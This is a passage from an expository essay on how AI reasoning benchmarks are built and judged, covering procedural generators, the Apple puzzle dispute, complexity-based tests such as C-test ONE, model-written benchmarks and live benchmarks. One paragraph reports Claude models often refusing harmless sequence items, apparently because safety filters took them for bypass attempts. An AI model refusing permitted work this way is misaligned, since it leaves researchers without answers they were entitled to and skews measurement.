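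A careless design can also reveal the answer. If the network program listed the links of the hidden route first, anyone who had read the code could copy the answer. If the prime program derived all its random choices from a 32-bit seed, it could produce only about 4.3 billion different items, and someone with the code could generate them all and look up the right one. A thousand computers, each making a thousand items a second, would need about 72 minutes. A 128-bit seed would make this attack impractical.

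With a sensible design, then, solving the items takes more than knowing the program. But Chollet's conclusion can be true even where this step fails, because a program written only to factor numbers could get a perfect score on moderately large products of primes and be unable to do anything else. Making items hard to reverse stops people from reading the answers out of the code, but it doesn't make the test broader.

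### When learning the method is enough

Srivastava and colleagues reply that learning a general method is the ability BeyondBench is meant to measure. They are right when the claim is about a particular skill. If we want to know whether a model can sort lists or solve Sudokus, it doesn't matter how many it has practised on.

The reply doesn't work for claims about intelligence in Chollet's sense, which is how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. If two models get the same Sudoku score after one has practised on ten puzzles and the other on ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, but we can't identify it from the scores.

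The reply also assumes that the model has learned the general method rather than one that works only on the generator's usual output. BeyondBench's arithmetic lists have between 8 and 64 numbers, and its Sudokus have 30 to 50 empty cells. A model could have learned a procedure that fails on a list of 100 numbers, and testing it on new items from the same range would not reveal the failure, however many were used.

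A good score therefore means different things depending on whether the test uses new seeds, harder settings of the same generator, or a generator the model was not trained on.

### New seeds

A system that has practised on too few seeds can fail on new ones. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game. They then tested the agents on levels they hadn't seen. All the agents had the same playing time in training, so those with fewer levels replayed them more often.

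In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where failing any level sent the agent back to the first one. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. Their performance on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

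An agent trained on a large supply of seeds therefore has to learn more than a list of levels, but in Chollet's view it still doesn't have to learn much. Chollet had already criticised CoinRun, which became one of the 16 Procgen games, because its test levels come from a generator that the developers know in advance. Chollet would instead have an agent train on one game and then learn several related games that its developers have never seen. The agent's score would depend on how much practice it needed to become good at each new game.

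### New difficulty levels

Most generators have a setting that makes the items harder. Zeng and colleagues designed theirs so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For example, if you can sort any list of eleven numbers, you can sort any list of ten, because you can add a number smaller than the rest and ignore it afterwards. The reverse doesn't hold, so a model that trains on short lists and then sorts much longer ones has probably learned a real method.

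Generators differ widely in what they change between levels. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 520 generators of visual problems, each with ten levels. At the lowest level of its angle generator, the model must find the third angle of a triangle from the other two, while the highest level requires a chain of four deductions. Another designer might have treated these two levels as separate generators.

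Models usually do worse at higher difficulty levels. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) compared easy and hard settings in *Reasoning Gym*, a library of over 100 generators. On the hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini was 72 points lower on code tasks, 34 points lower on graph problems and 26 points lower on algorithmic tasks. They suggest that models may be applying solution templates instead of reasoning robustly. But people also make more mistakes on harder problems, so a drop doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the method.

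We learn more if we control the model's training data. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 40 generators of mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 1,000 problems at a time. After training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle, the model gained 61 points on new puzzles at those levels and 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the levels used in training but only 8 on harder problems.

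For greatest common divisors, the same training raised accuracy at level 3 from 6 to 10 percent. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3 percent. The same training procedure seems to have taught the model a method that extends to harder problems in one case and hardly at all in another.

Sun and colleagues also wrote test problems that look like the practice problems but need a different approach. In one practice problem, the model has to count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through cases. In the test problem, there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters, and the model has to count the words of length n. Working through cases is impractical for large n, but the model can start with all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

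Training improved the model's results on the problems it practised, but its accuracy on these variants stayed near zero in most settings. The model also did poorly on problems that combine two skills it had practised separately. A larger model with more practice might do better, but the results show that two similarly worded problems from the same family can need very different methods.

### Apple's puzzles and the limits of making items larger

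*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, is the best-known test of this kind and the most disputed. It made four puzzles harder by adding pieces, and tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each made 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and produce.

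Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

They then gave the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This casts doubt on the claim that working out the rule is enough to solve every item, because these models were given the rule and still failed. To solve the puzzle, the models also had to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

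Critics, among them Alex Lawsen, objected that the test itself caused many of the failures. As Srivastava and colleagues summarise the objections, some of the solutions were longer than the models could write. Their own estimate of about 12 tokens per move lets us check this for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 372 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,060 |
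| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,140 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 98,292 |

By this estimate, no model could have listed the moves for 13 or more disks within 64,000 tokens, so failures at those sizes can't be used to judge reasoning. BeyondBench avoids the problem by leaving out items whose shortest solution wouldn't fit. For models that can write 32,000 tokens, it stops at eight disks.

But Claude was already failing at eight disks, where the list of moves uses less than 5 percent of the token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, and the study concludes that it wasn't the main constraint.

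A second possibility is that longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) works out how the length of the best solution grows in each of Apple's puzzles. An extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. In Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks, the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. Increasing a puzzle's size by one therefore lengthens the solution by different amounts in different puzzles.

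If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it will solve a puzzle with n disks with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect with five disks. If we take that to mean 95 percent, p is about 0.9983, and the formula predicts that Claude would solve about 66 percent of puzzles with eight disks. But the solutions in its working were almost never right with eight or more disks. Its first mistake also came earlier in a puzzle with 12 disks (before move 50) than in one with 10 (after move 100). A constant rate of slips can't explain either result, so the larger puzzles must have made individual moves less reliable too.

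One objection to the tests by Shojaee and colleagues is that some of their River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with three places whenever there were more than three pairs. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with N pairs and k places in the boat has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With three places, the limit is five pairs, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution.

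This invalidates the results for the larger River Crossing puzzles, but Claude also failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves. It typically made an error after only about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, the Tower of Hanoi results partly reflect practice, which Chollet wanted tests to control for.

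The objections therefore rule out the largest puzzles as evidence, but the collapse on smaller puzzles still stands, at least for these models, which newer models have long since overtaken. The objections also show that a generator's author has to check that puzzles are solvable at every size, since a setting that seems only to make a puzzle harder can make it impossible.

The dispute is also about what counts as solving a puzzle. A few lines of code can print the moves for any number of disks, so a model that can write and run programs doesn't have to carry out each step itself. Srivastava and colleagues found that removing these tools lowered overall accuracy on BeyondBench by about 17 percent for GPT-5 and 44 percent for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. A test without tools measures how reliably a model can carry out a method by itself, so a model can score poorly even if it knows the method.

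### Generators kept out of training

A held-out generator is used only for testing, and none of its items or close variants appear in the training data. It comes closer to what Chollet asked for, because the model can't have been trained on the generator used to test it.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small model, on several generators from one domain and tested it on a different generator from the same domain. Its accuracy rose from 5.0 to 16.7 percent in algebra and from 52.3 to 59.7 percent on algorithmic tasks, but only from 40.3 to 42.3 percent on tasks in the library's cognition category. Each test used 50 problems, so a gain of 2 points amounts to one more right answer. One held-out generator also covers too little of a domain to be strong evidence of improvement across it.

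They also trained versions of the model on one domain and tested them on others. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |

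The large gains in algebra cannot have come from learning algebra generators, since these versions were not trained on any. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers properly, which the training also rewarded. That would help explain why the model scored less than 1 percent in geometry before training.

How well training on generated problems transfers to established benchmarks seems to depend heavily on the model. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics generators, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the standard error of about 1.2.

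Zeng and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They picked 50 of their 400 generators at random, took 50 problems from each, and used these 2,500 problems only for testing. They then trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the other generators, with the same training setup each time. For all four models, training on more generators led to higher accuracy on the held-out ones. A single generator can produce unlimited practice problems, so the benefit came from more kinds of problem. This parallels the earlier finding that adding a template to a test is more useful than adding an item.

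The 50 test generators were a random sample, so the results should apply to the whole collection of 400. But random selection can put similar generators in both the training and test sets. The collection includes two versions of a skyscraper puzzle, two of a puzzle called Binario and two problems about routes that visit every point in a network. If one member of such a pair was in the test set, the other had a 64 percent chance (256 in 399) of being among the 256 training generators. Some test generators therefore probably closely resembled ones used in training.

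Tests that Zeng and colleagues didn't write are therefore a useful check. They took a small model that had stopped improving on its original training data and trained it on all 400 generators. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training instead raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing power. So training on generators can improve performance on other tests, though 3 points is a modest gain from 400 kinds of problem.

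Combining generators is another way to get variety. Chollet also objected that a fixed program limits how diverse and complex its tasks can be. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, raise this limit by feeding the output of one generator's task into another. In one kind of combined problem, the model must give the result of every step. In another, it is given the starting point, the final result and the steps in a jumbled order, and must find an order that works. If every output could serve as every input, 50 generators would give about 15.6 billion different chains of six steps.

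Xiang and colleagues compared training on 300 separate generators with training on combinations of the same 300, using the same number of problems. On six benchmarks that they hadn't used to build the problems, one model's average score rose from 48.2 to 48.8 with separate generators and to 51.3 with combinations. A second model's average rose from 58.8 to 60.1 and 61.1, respectively. In another experiment, a smaller model did about as well with combinations of only 50 generators as with 300 separate ones. The number of generators is therefore an imperfect guide to a collection's variety. But combinations only reuse the basic operations in the original generators and can't add new ones. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that developers should add more complex rules as well as more instances.

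Even an outside benchmark may not be fully independent of the training generators. Yang and colleagues trained three models on their 520 visual generators and tested them on ten existing benchmarks, where average scores rose by 2.5 to 3.1 points. But the team had chosen which abilities the generators should cover by surveying existing benchmarks and datasets, including five of the ten test benchmarks. So although the models hadn't trained on the test questions, the people who wrote the generators knew what kinds of question to expect. A stricter test would have one team write the training generators and another write the test generators, with neither seeing the other's work.

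## Generators meant to cover every kind of pattern

Every generator described so far relies on operations that someone chose to include. The most ambitious reply to the openness objection is to draw on all possible programs instead. Every computable pattern is the output of some program, so such a test could produce any of them.

A test meant to cover every kind of pattern needs a way to choose among infinitely many programs and a way to tell how hard each item is. Designers have usually tried to get both from a measure of how complicated a pattern is.

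### Measuring how complicated a pattern is

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10. But Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. The formula is 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4) multiplied out. The second part is zero for the first four terms, and by changing the 2 in front of it we can make the fifth term any number we like. The four numbers therefore can't settle what comes next. People answer 10 because "double k" is the simpler rule.

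Kolmogorov complexity gives "simpler" an exact meaning. We first pick a computer U that can run any program, which we call the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x is the length ℓ, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes this machine print x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce them.

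Nobody can compute K in general. To be sure of having the shortest program, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those run on and on without showing whether they will ever print x. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids this problem by also counting the running time τ:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) }.

A program that has already run for too long can't be the minimum, so we can stop it and move on.

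Suppose that, on some machine, the best program for 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 has 20 bits and runs for 16 steps, while the best program for 2, 4, 6, 8, 58 has 60 bits and runs for 64 steps. The first sequence has a Kt of 20 + 4 = 24 bits, and the second has a Kt of 60 + 6 = 66 bits.

We can also use these figures to estimate how long a blind search would take. Someone who doesn't know the rule can try all programs, starting with the shortest and allowing more time as the search goes on. This finds a program of length ℓ and running time τ within about 2^ℓ × τ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ. So a figure of 24 bits corresponds to about 17 million steps, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps.

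### The C-test and universal intelligence

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado turned these ideas into a test in 1998. In their C-test (the C stood for comprehension), people had to continue sequences of letters. Programs in a very simple language produced the sequences, and the difficulty of a sequence depended on the shortest program that a systematic search could find to produce it.

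They kept an item only if it was "unquestionable", meaning that no program of similar length fits the letters shown but continues them differently. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a sequence that fails this test. "The nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "one a, then every letter twice" continues it with d, and the two rules are about equally simple. By the same standard, 58 does not rule out 10 as the answer to the number sequence, because the formula for 58 is much longer.

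The 1998 test could include only items that its own search could solve. Anyone who knew the language and had a faster computer could run the same search. This is a version of Chollet's objection to a fixed "master" program.

Legg and Hutter extended the idea from sequences to every environment in which an agent can act and receive rewards. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's universal intelligence is

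Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments.

This has the same form as the expected score on an item generator, but the sum includes every computable task, so nobody can object that it covers too few tasks.

The problem is how the environments are weighted. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe than another therefore counts for about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. By the same reasoning, an excellent knowledge of tax law would add almost nothing to a system's score.

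As with the addition program, a different distribution over the same support can give a very different score. Here the support contains everything, so only the distribution is left to choose, and not everyone accepts Legg and Hutter's choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

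Another problem with the formula is that K is incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that we can only compute the measure in the limit, so it doesn't translate easily into a practical test.

### How C-test ONE works

Hernández-Orallo released C-test ONE, a new version of the C-test, in October 2026. It uses a language model as the reference machine, so its programs are instructions in English. It also starts with the rule and generates the sequence from it, so the examiner no longer has to solve the items.

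A language model gives a probability to each token, given the text before it. The cost of a piece of text in bits is

cost(s) = −Σ log₂ P(next token | the text so far).

A token that the model considers certain adds nothing to a program's length, one with a 1 in 2 chance adds 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance adds about 10 bits. "The days of the week" is therefore a short program. On the minimal computer of the 1998 test, someone would have had to spell out all seven names.

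Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes the rules from a theme, such as the months of the year, and a target number of facts to recall and operations to perform. One rule takes the name of the nth month, reverses it, keeps the first three letters and adds n, which gives yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5 and so on. Each item must then pass three filters.

The first filter checks that the rule is clear. The same model runs the rule several times in fresh sessions, and an item passes only if the results agree. Of 151 items, 107 passed.

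The second filter looks for rival continuations. Gemini rewords the rule in several ways, and the pattern's length in bits is that of the wording that takes the fewest bits and still works. For the months item this was 128.3 bits, with Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. Gemini also writes rival rules that fit the terms shown and then diverge, and the software adds some mechanical ones, such as repeating the terms shown.

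A rival blocks the item unless its description is at least 20.6 bits longer than the rule's. The shortest phrase that adds an exception takes 20.6 bits, so restating the rule with an exception at the end can't block it. If a rival blocks the item, the test shows more terms and checks again. The months item needed only five terms, because its shortest rival was 159.5 bits long. This filter left 71 items.

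In the third filter, certification, Qwen3-14B sees the terms and a hint, and has to continue the sequence for up to 20 more terms. The item's difficulty is

Kt = cost(hint, given the terms shown) + log₂(tokens written),

using the cheapest hint that works. With no hint, Qwen3-14B didn't notice the months at all. With "nth month" it got 4 of the 20 terms right. "Month names reversed" was enough. That hint cost 39.5 bits and the model wrote 1,792 tokens, so the difficulty is 39.5 + 10.8 = 50.3 bits. In all, 51 items passed.

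A weak model can certify items for much stronger ones because it only has to apply a rule it is given, while the models taking the test have to discover the rule. The prime-number generator in the previous section relied on the same asymmetry.

One of the hardest items has a rule that goes through the snooker balls in order of value. For the fourth term, the ball is brown, worth 4 points. The rule multiplies 4 by 4 to get 16, squares it to get 256, adds the digits to get 13, adds the term's position to get 17, and reverses the digits, so the term is "brown 71". If the result is even, the rule also halves it. Qwen3-14B could continue this sequence only when it had the full original rule, which gave the item a difficulty of about 303 bits.

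### What the twelve models got right

Hernández-Orallo gave the items to twelve models, ranging from two small open models to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model had three attempts to give the next five terms of every sequence, and an attempt failed if any term was wrong. No model solved the snooker item in any attempt.

Success fell steadily as the measured difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (95 percent interval −0.87 to −0.67):

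| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

This is a good result for a measure that uses no data about how the tested models perform. With most benchmarks, researchers can't tell how hard an item is until someone has tried it.

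It is weaker evidence for Kt in particular. Leaving out the running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. A measure based only on the terms shown, ignoring the rule, gives −0.68, which isn't significantly different from −0.79 with 51 items. Counting the characters in the simplest wording of the rule gives −0.70. The results clearly show that items with long descriptions are harder, but not yet that the theory behind Kt improves much on simpler measures of length.

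Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to one half. He compared these abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and includes ten of the twelve models, and found a rank correlation of +0.76.

The comparison bears on the openness objection because it suggests that a narrow set of puzzles can predict performance on a much wider range of tasks. But the ten models differ greatly in strength, which makes them easy to rank. The index also summarises other benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't cover the kinds of task those benchmarks omit.

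The test reportedly includes items beyond the reach of current models. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the twelve models, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. Items between those two levels could measure stronger models.

But only ten items lie in that window. GPT-5.6-sol got 27 percent of its attempts on them right and solved two of the ten in most attempts. With so few items, its true solve rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

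Two of the ten items also weren't very hard. The six strongest models got 78 percent of their attempts right on one and 61 percent on the other. The descriptions that Qwen3-14B needed for these items spelled out lists such as the colours of the rainbow, and the added length made the items look complex.

Some of the Claude results should also be read with caution. These models often refused to answer, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified the cryptic sequences as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model, and he estimates that about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1 came from a substitute. Excluding the answers that were still missing doesn't change the overall correlation.

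### The choice of reference machine

All these difficulties depend on the reference machine, which is the part of the design that theorists have argued about most. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For any two reference machines U and U′, there is a constant c such that, for every sequence x,

K_U′(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

The proof is that U′ can run any program written for U if we first give it an interpreter, and c is the length of that interpreter. The constant doesn't depend on x, so a thousand-bit interpreter hardly matters for a sequence with a complexity of ten million bits.

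Test items are much shorter than that. In the earlier example, the sequence ending in 10 had a complexity of 20 bits and the one ending in 58 had 60. If c is 100 bits, switching to another machine could reverse their order. In Legg and Hutter's formula, 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. They expect the constant to be small for any reasonable machine, but the theorem includes no criterion for which machines are reasonable.

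C-test ONE shows differences of this size between quite similar machines. The months item has a difficulty of 50.3 bits under Qwen3-14B, 113.5 under the smaller Qwen3-8B and 127.7 under Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The other two models couldn't continue the sequence from a short hint and needed the whole rule.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of weights can almost entirely determine an agent's score. For example, an environment could give no reward forever after one particular first action and the maximum reward forever after any other. If this environment gets 99 percent of the total weight and the other 1 percent is divided among all environments in their old proportions, every computable environment still has some weight. But an agent that starts with the wrong action now scores at most 0.01, while every other agent scores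 at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter choose new weights that make AIXI score close to the bottom, although this theoretical agent gets the highest possible score under the original weights. They also show that, under some choice of weights, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest intelligence score.

Requiring a machine that is close to some standard one may not exclude such weights, because the weights in this example are closer than they look. Each of the other environments keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight, which is equivalent to adding less than 7 bits to its complexity. The trap is a simple environment, so its complexity need not fall by much either. Leike and Hutter add that requiring a short interpreter in both directions only shifts the choice to the standard machine, which is the relocation claim applied to the most general test that anyone has proposed.

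The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction than for action. If a predictor based on Kolmogorov complexity observes an endless sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the reference machine changes the limit on its total number of mistakes only by a constant. The items in the C-test are prediction problems, so traps like the one above don't arise. But each item asks for only five terms, and the constant could easily be large enough to allow mistakes on all five.

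Hernández-Orallo accepts that someone has to choose a machine, but argues that using a language model ties the choice to human culture. A language model assigns low complexity to what people commonly know and say, so its difficulty ratings are meaningful to people, while those of an arbitrary minimal computer may not be.

His results give this some support. The twelve tested models ranked in nearly the same order under all three reference models, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, but they kept their proportions, as lengths do when converted from yards to feet. Yet two of the three reference models belong to the same family, and all three are language models, so we can't infer from their agreement what results a very different machine would give.

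The reply is good if the purpose is to measure abilities that matter to people. But accepting it means giving up the claim to neutrality that made universal tests attractive, because which patterns count as simple now depends on what one company's model learned from its training text.

### Patterns that never reach the test

In principle, C-test ONE could use any rule that someone can state in English. In practice its range is much narrower.

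Gemini drew its rules from a pool of 350 themes in 61 domains. The most common domains were cuisine, sport, law, farming and games. Under its instructions, about a quarter of the themes should be well-known texts, and only texts written in English and published before 1900 are allowed. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that Western culture dominates the items, and suggests that other languages and cultures could have their own versions with different models.

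The software tries to fill a grid that runs from zero to three facts and from zero to seven operations. That grid and the list of themes determine how often each kind of pattern appears, so these weights don't come from Kolmogorov complexity either. Kt only measures how hard the resulting items are.

Certification narrows the range further, because Qwen3-14B must be able to carry out each rule by itself within 12,000 tokens. This excludes rules that use a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the result. Such a rule takes one line to state, so its measured difficulty would be low, although the sequence would be practically impossible to continue. Hernández-Orallo calls this the serious case for his measure. These items stay out of the test only because a language model can't compute a hash without running code.

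The filter for rivals can also miss some. The models mostly failed one certified item whose opening also fitted a nursery rhyme. The rhyme was a simpler reading than the intended rule, but Gemini hadn't produced it. Hernández-Orallo found that fewer rivals would rarely have changed the decisions, though he notes that this doesn't prove the search finds every rival.

The sequence format is the broadest limit. We can write any computable pattern as a sequence, but every item in C-test ONE must have exactly one acceptable continuation. That rules out most writing, design and negotiation tasks, where many answers can be good. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. These would test planning and action but would still need a definite solution.

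### Language models that write whole benchmarks

C-test ONE lets a language model invent the rules but fixes the form of the question. A more open design lets the model write a complete benchmark, including several kinds of question, their answers and each item's intended difficulty. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write such benchmarks.

They started from four existing benchmarks, on computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and feel). They summarized each benchmark's topics, typical terms and requirements in a "domain card". Six models then wrote new tests from these cards, and two others also wrote tests for English-language computer science. Quotas fixed the mix of topics, formats and difficulty levels, and about a quarter of the questions were meant to exploit models' typical weaknesses.

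At least ten models answered the questions. Software marked the answers where it could, and a language model graded the rest, about 22 percent. After automatic checks for ambiguous questions, wrong answers and other faults, 14,893 of the 16,669 questions remained.

Zheng and colleagues judged each designer partly by the share of its questions that failed these checks and partly by how well the rest separated strong models from weak ones. They measured this separation, called discrimination, as the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the other questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini came first on both measures, with 3.5 percent of its questions rejected and an average discrimination of 0.30. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next came last on both, with 14.1 percent and 0.19.

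Designers with more rejected questions also tended to have lower discrimination among their surviving questions (correlation about −0.62). Zheng and colleagues suggest that many tests look hard because their questions are unclear or wrong. This is a particular danger when nobody can solve the questions, since a model's failure on a faulty question looks the same as failure on a difficult one.

The automatic checks seem to have worked reasonably well. Two people reviewed 146 of the generated questions, and at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five. But they agreed only weakly on which questions were flawed, so this figure is approximate.

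Models' skill at writing tests was only moderately related to their skill at answering them (rank correlation of about 0.37). Few models served in both roles, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that tests will not automatically improve as models do. Design skill also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next ranked last of the six designers overall but wrote the most discriminating questions in Chinese-language computer science.

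Such tests would also be unfair if models did better on questions written by their own family. This effect was usually small, and sometimes models did worse on those questions. In English-language computer science, OpenAI's models scored 94 percent on questions by their own family and 91 percent on the rest. Claude scored 79 percent on its own questions and 88 percent on others, possibly because its questions were harder.

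The models could write as many questions as the quotas required, but the topics came from the domain cards. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the cards inherit the gaps and biases of the benchmarks they were based on. None of the generated tests covers physics, law or creative writing, because none of the four original benchmarks did.

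## Tests renewed with new material over time

The generators described so far can only produce what their author, or a language model following the author's instructions, puts into them. Live benchmarks instead take their items from things that happen anyway, such as programming contests, bug reports and elections.

### Where live benchmarks get their items

LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues released in 2024, covers mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Many of its questions use recent competition problems, news articles, research abstracts and film synopses, though programs generate some of the logic puzzles. Software checks every reply against a stored answer or a fixed rule. The team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test would be renewed in six months. This schedule proved hard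 to maintain. No new release came between November 2024 and April 2025, so the test stayed the same during those months.

LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced the same year, keeps its old problems and records when each first appeared. The problems come from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and a model's program has to pass a set of tests. The dates let anyone calculate a model's score on only the problems newer than its training data. They also help expose leaks. One DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before its release, than on earlier ones.

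New contest problems aren't necessarily hard for AI. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on an annual AI competition, that AI reached 100 percent at the 2025 ICPC, a leading university programming contest. Contest setters write problems for students, so the problems don't get harder when models improve.

SWE-bench-Live (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to software repair. A largely automatic process finds recently reported bugs on GitHub that have been fixed, rebuilds the software as it was before each fix, and keeps the problem if the project's tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The first version had 1,319 problems from 93 projects, compared with 500 from twelve in SWE-bench Verified. One combination of model and agent software solved 43 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 19 percent of the new problems. Leaked answers to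 the older problems, harder new problems, or less familiar projects could explain the drop, and the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Forecasting tests have the best protection against leaks, because nobody knows the answers when the models reply. ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) issues new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, while a program fills templates with series such as share prices and economic statistics to make the rest. A model gives a probability p, and once the outcome o is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) its penalty is the Brier score,

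(p − o)².

A forecast of 80 percent receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50 percent gives a penalty of 0.25. The drawback is that results can take months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Many outcomes are also correlated. If share prices fall sharply one week, a hundred questions about a hundred companies may provide little more information than ten would.

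### What the outside world doesn't change

The author of a generated test writes the distribution D(x) from which its items come. Nobody writes the distribution for a live test, which removes one source of bias but also means that nobody knows what the distribution is. Hoeffding's inequality worked for generators because every test was a random draw from the same distribution. June's contest problems aren't a random draw from the distribution that produced May's, so a precise score for one month is only a rough guide to the next.

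A recent problem may still be of a familiar kind. Contest setters reuse ideas, and a bug report filed yesterday may describe a mistake that programmers have made for decades. A recent date does little more than rule out that a model copied that particular answer from its training data.

The organisers still choose the source and the filter. SWE-bench-Live can use only repairs that came with tests, which leaves out disagreements about what the software should do. ForecastBench needs a public source that will settle each question by a known date, and LiveBench needs answers that software can mark. However much new material arrives, these requirements exclude most tasks that have many good answers and no agreed way of scoring them, as was also true of C-test ONE.

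### Comparing scores from different months

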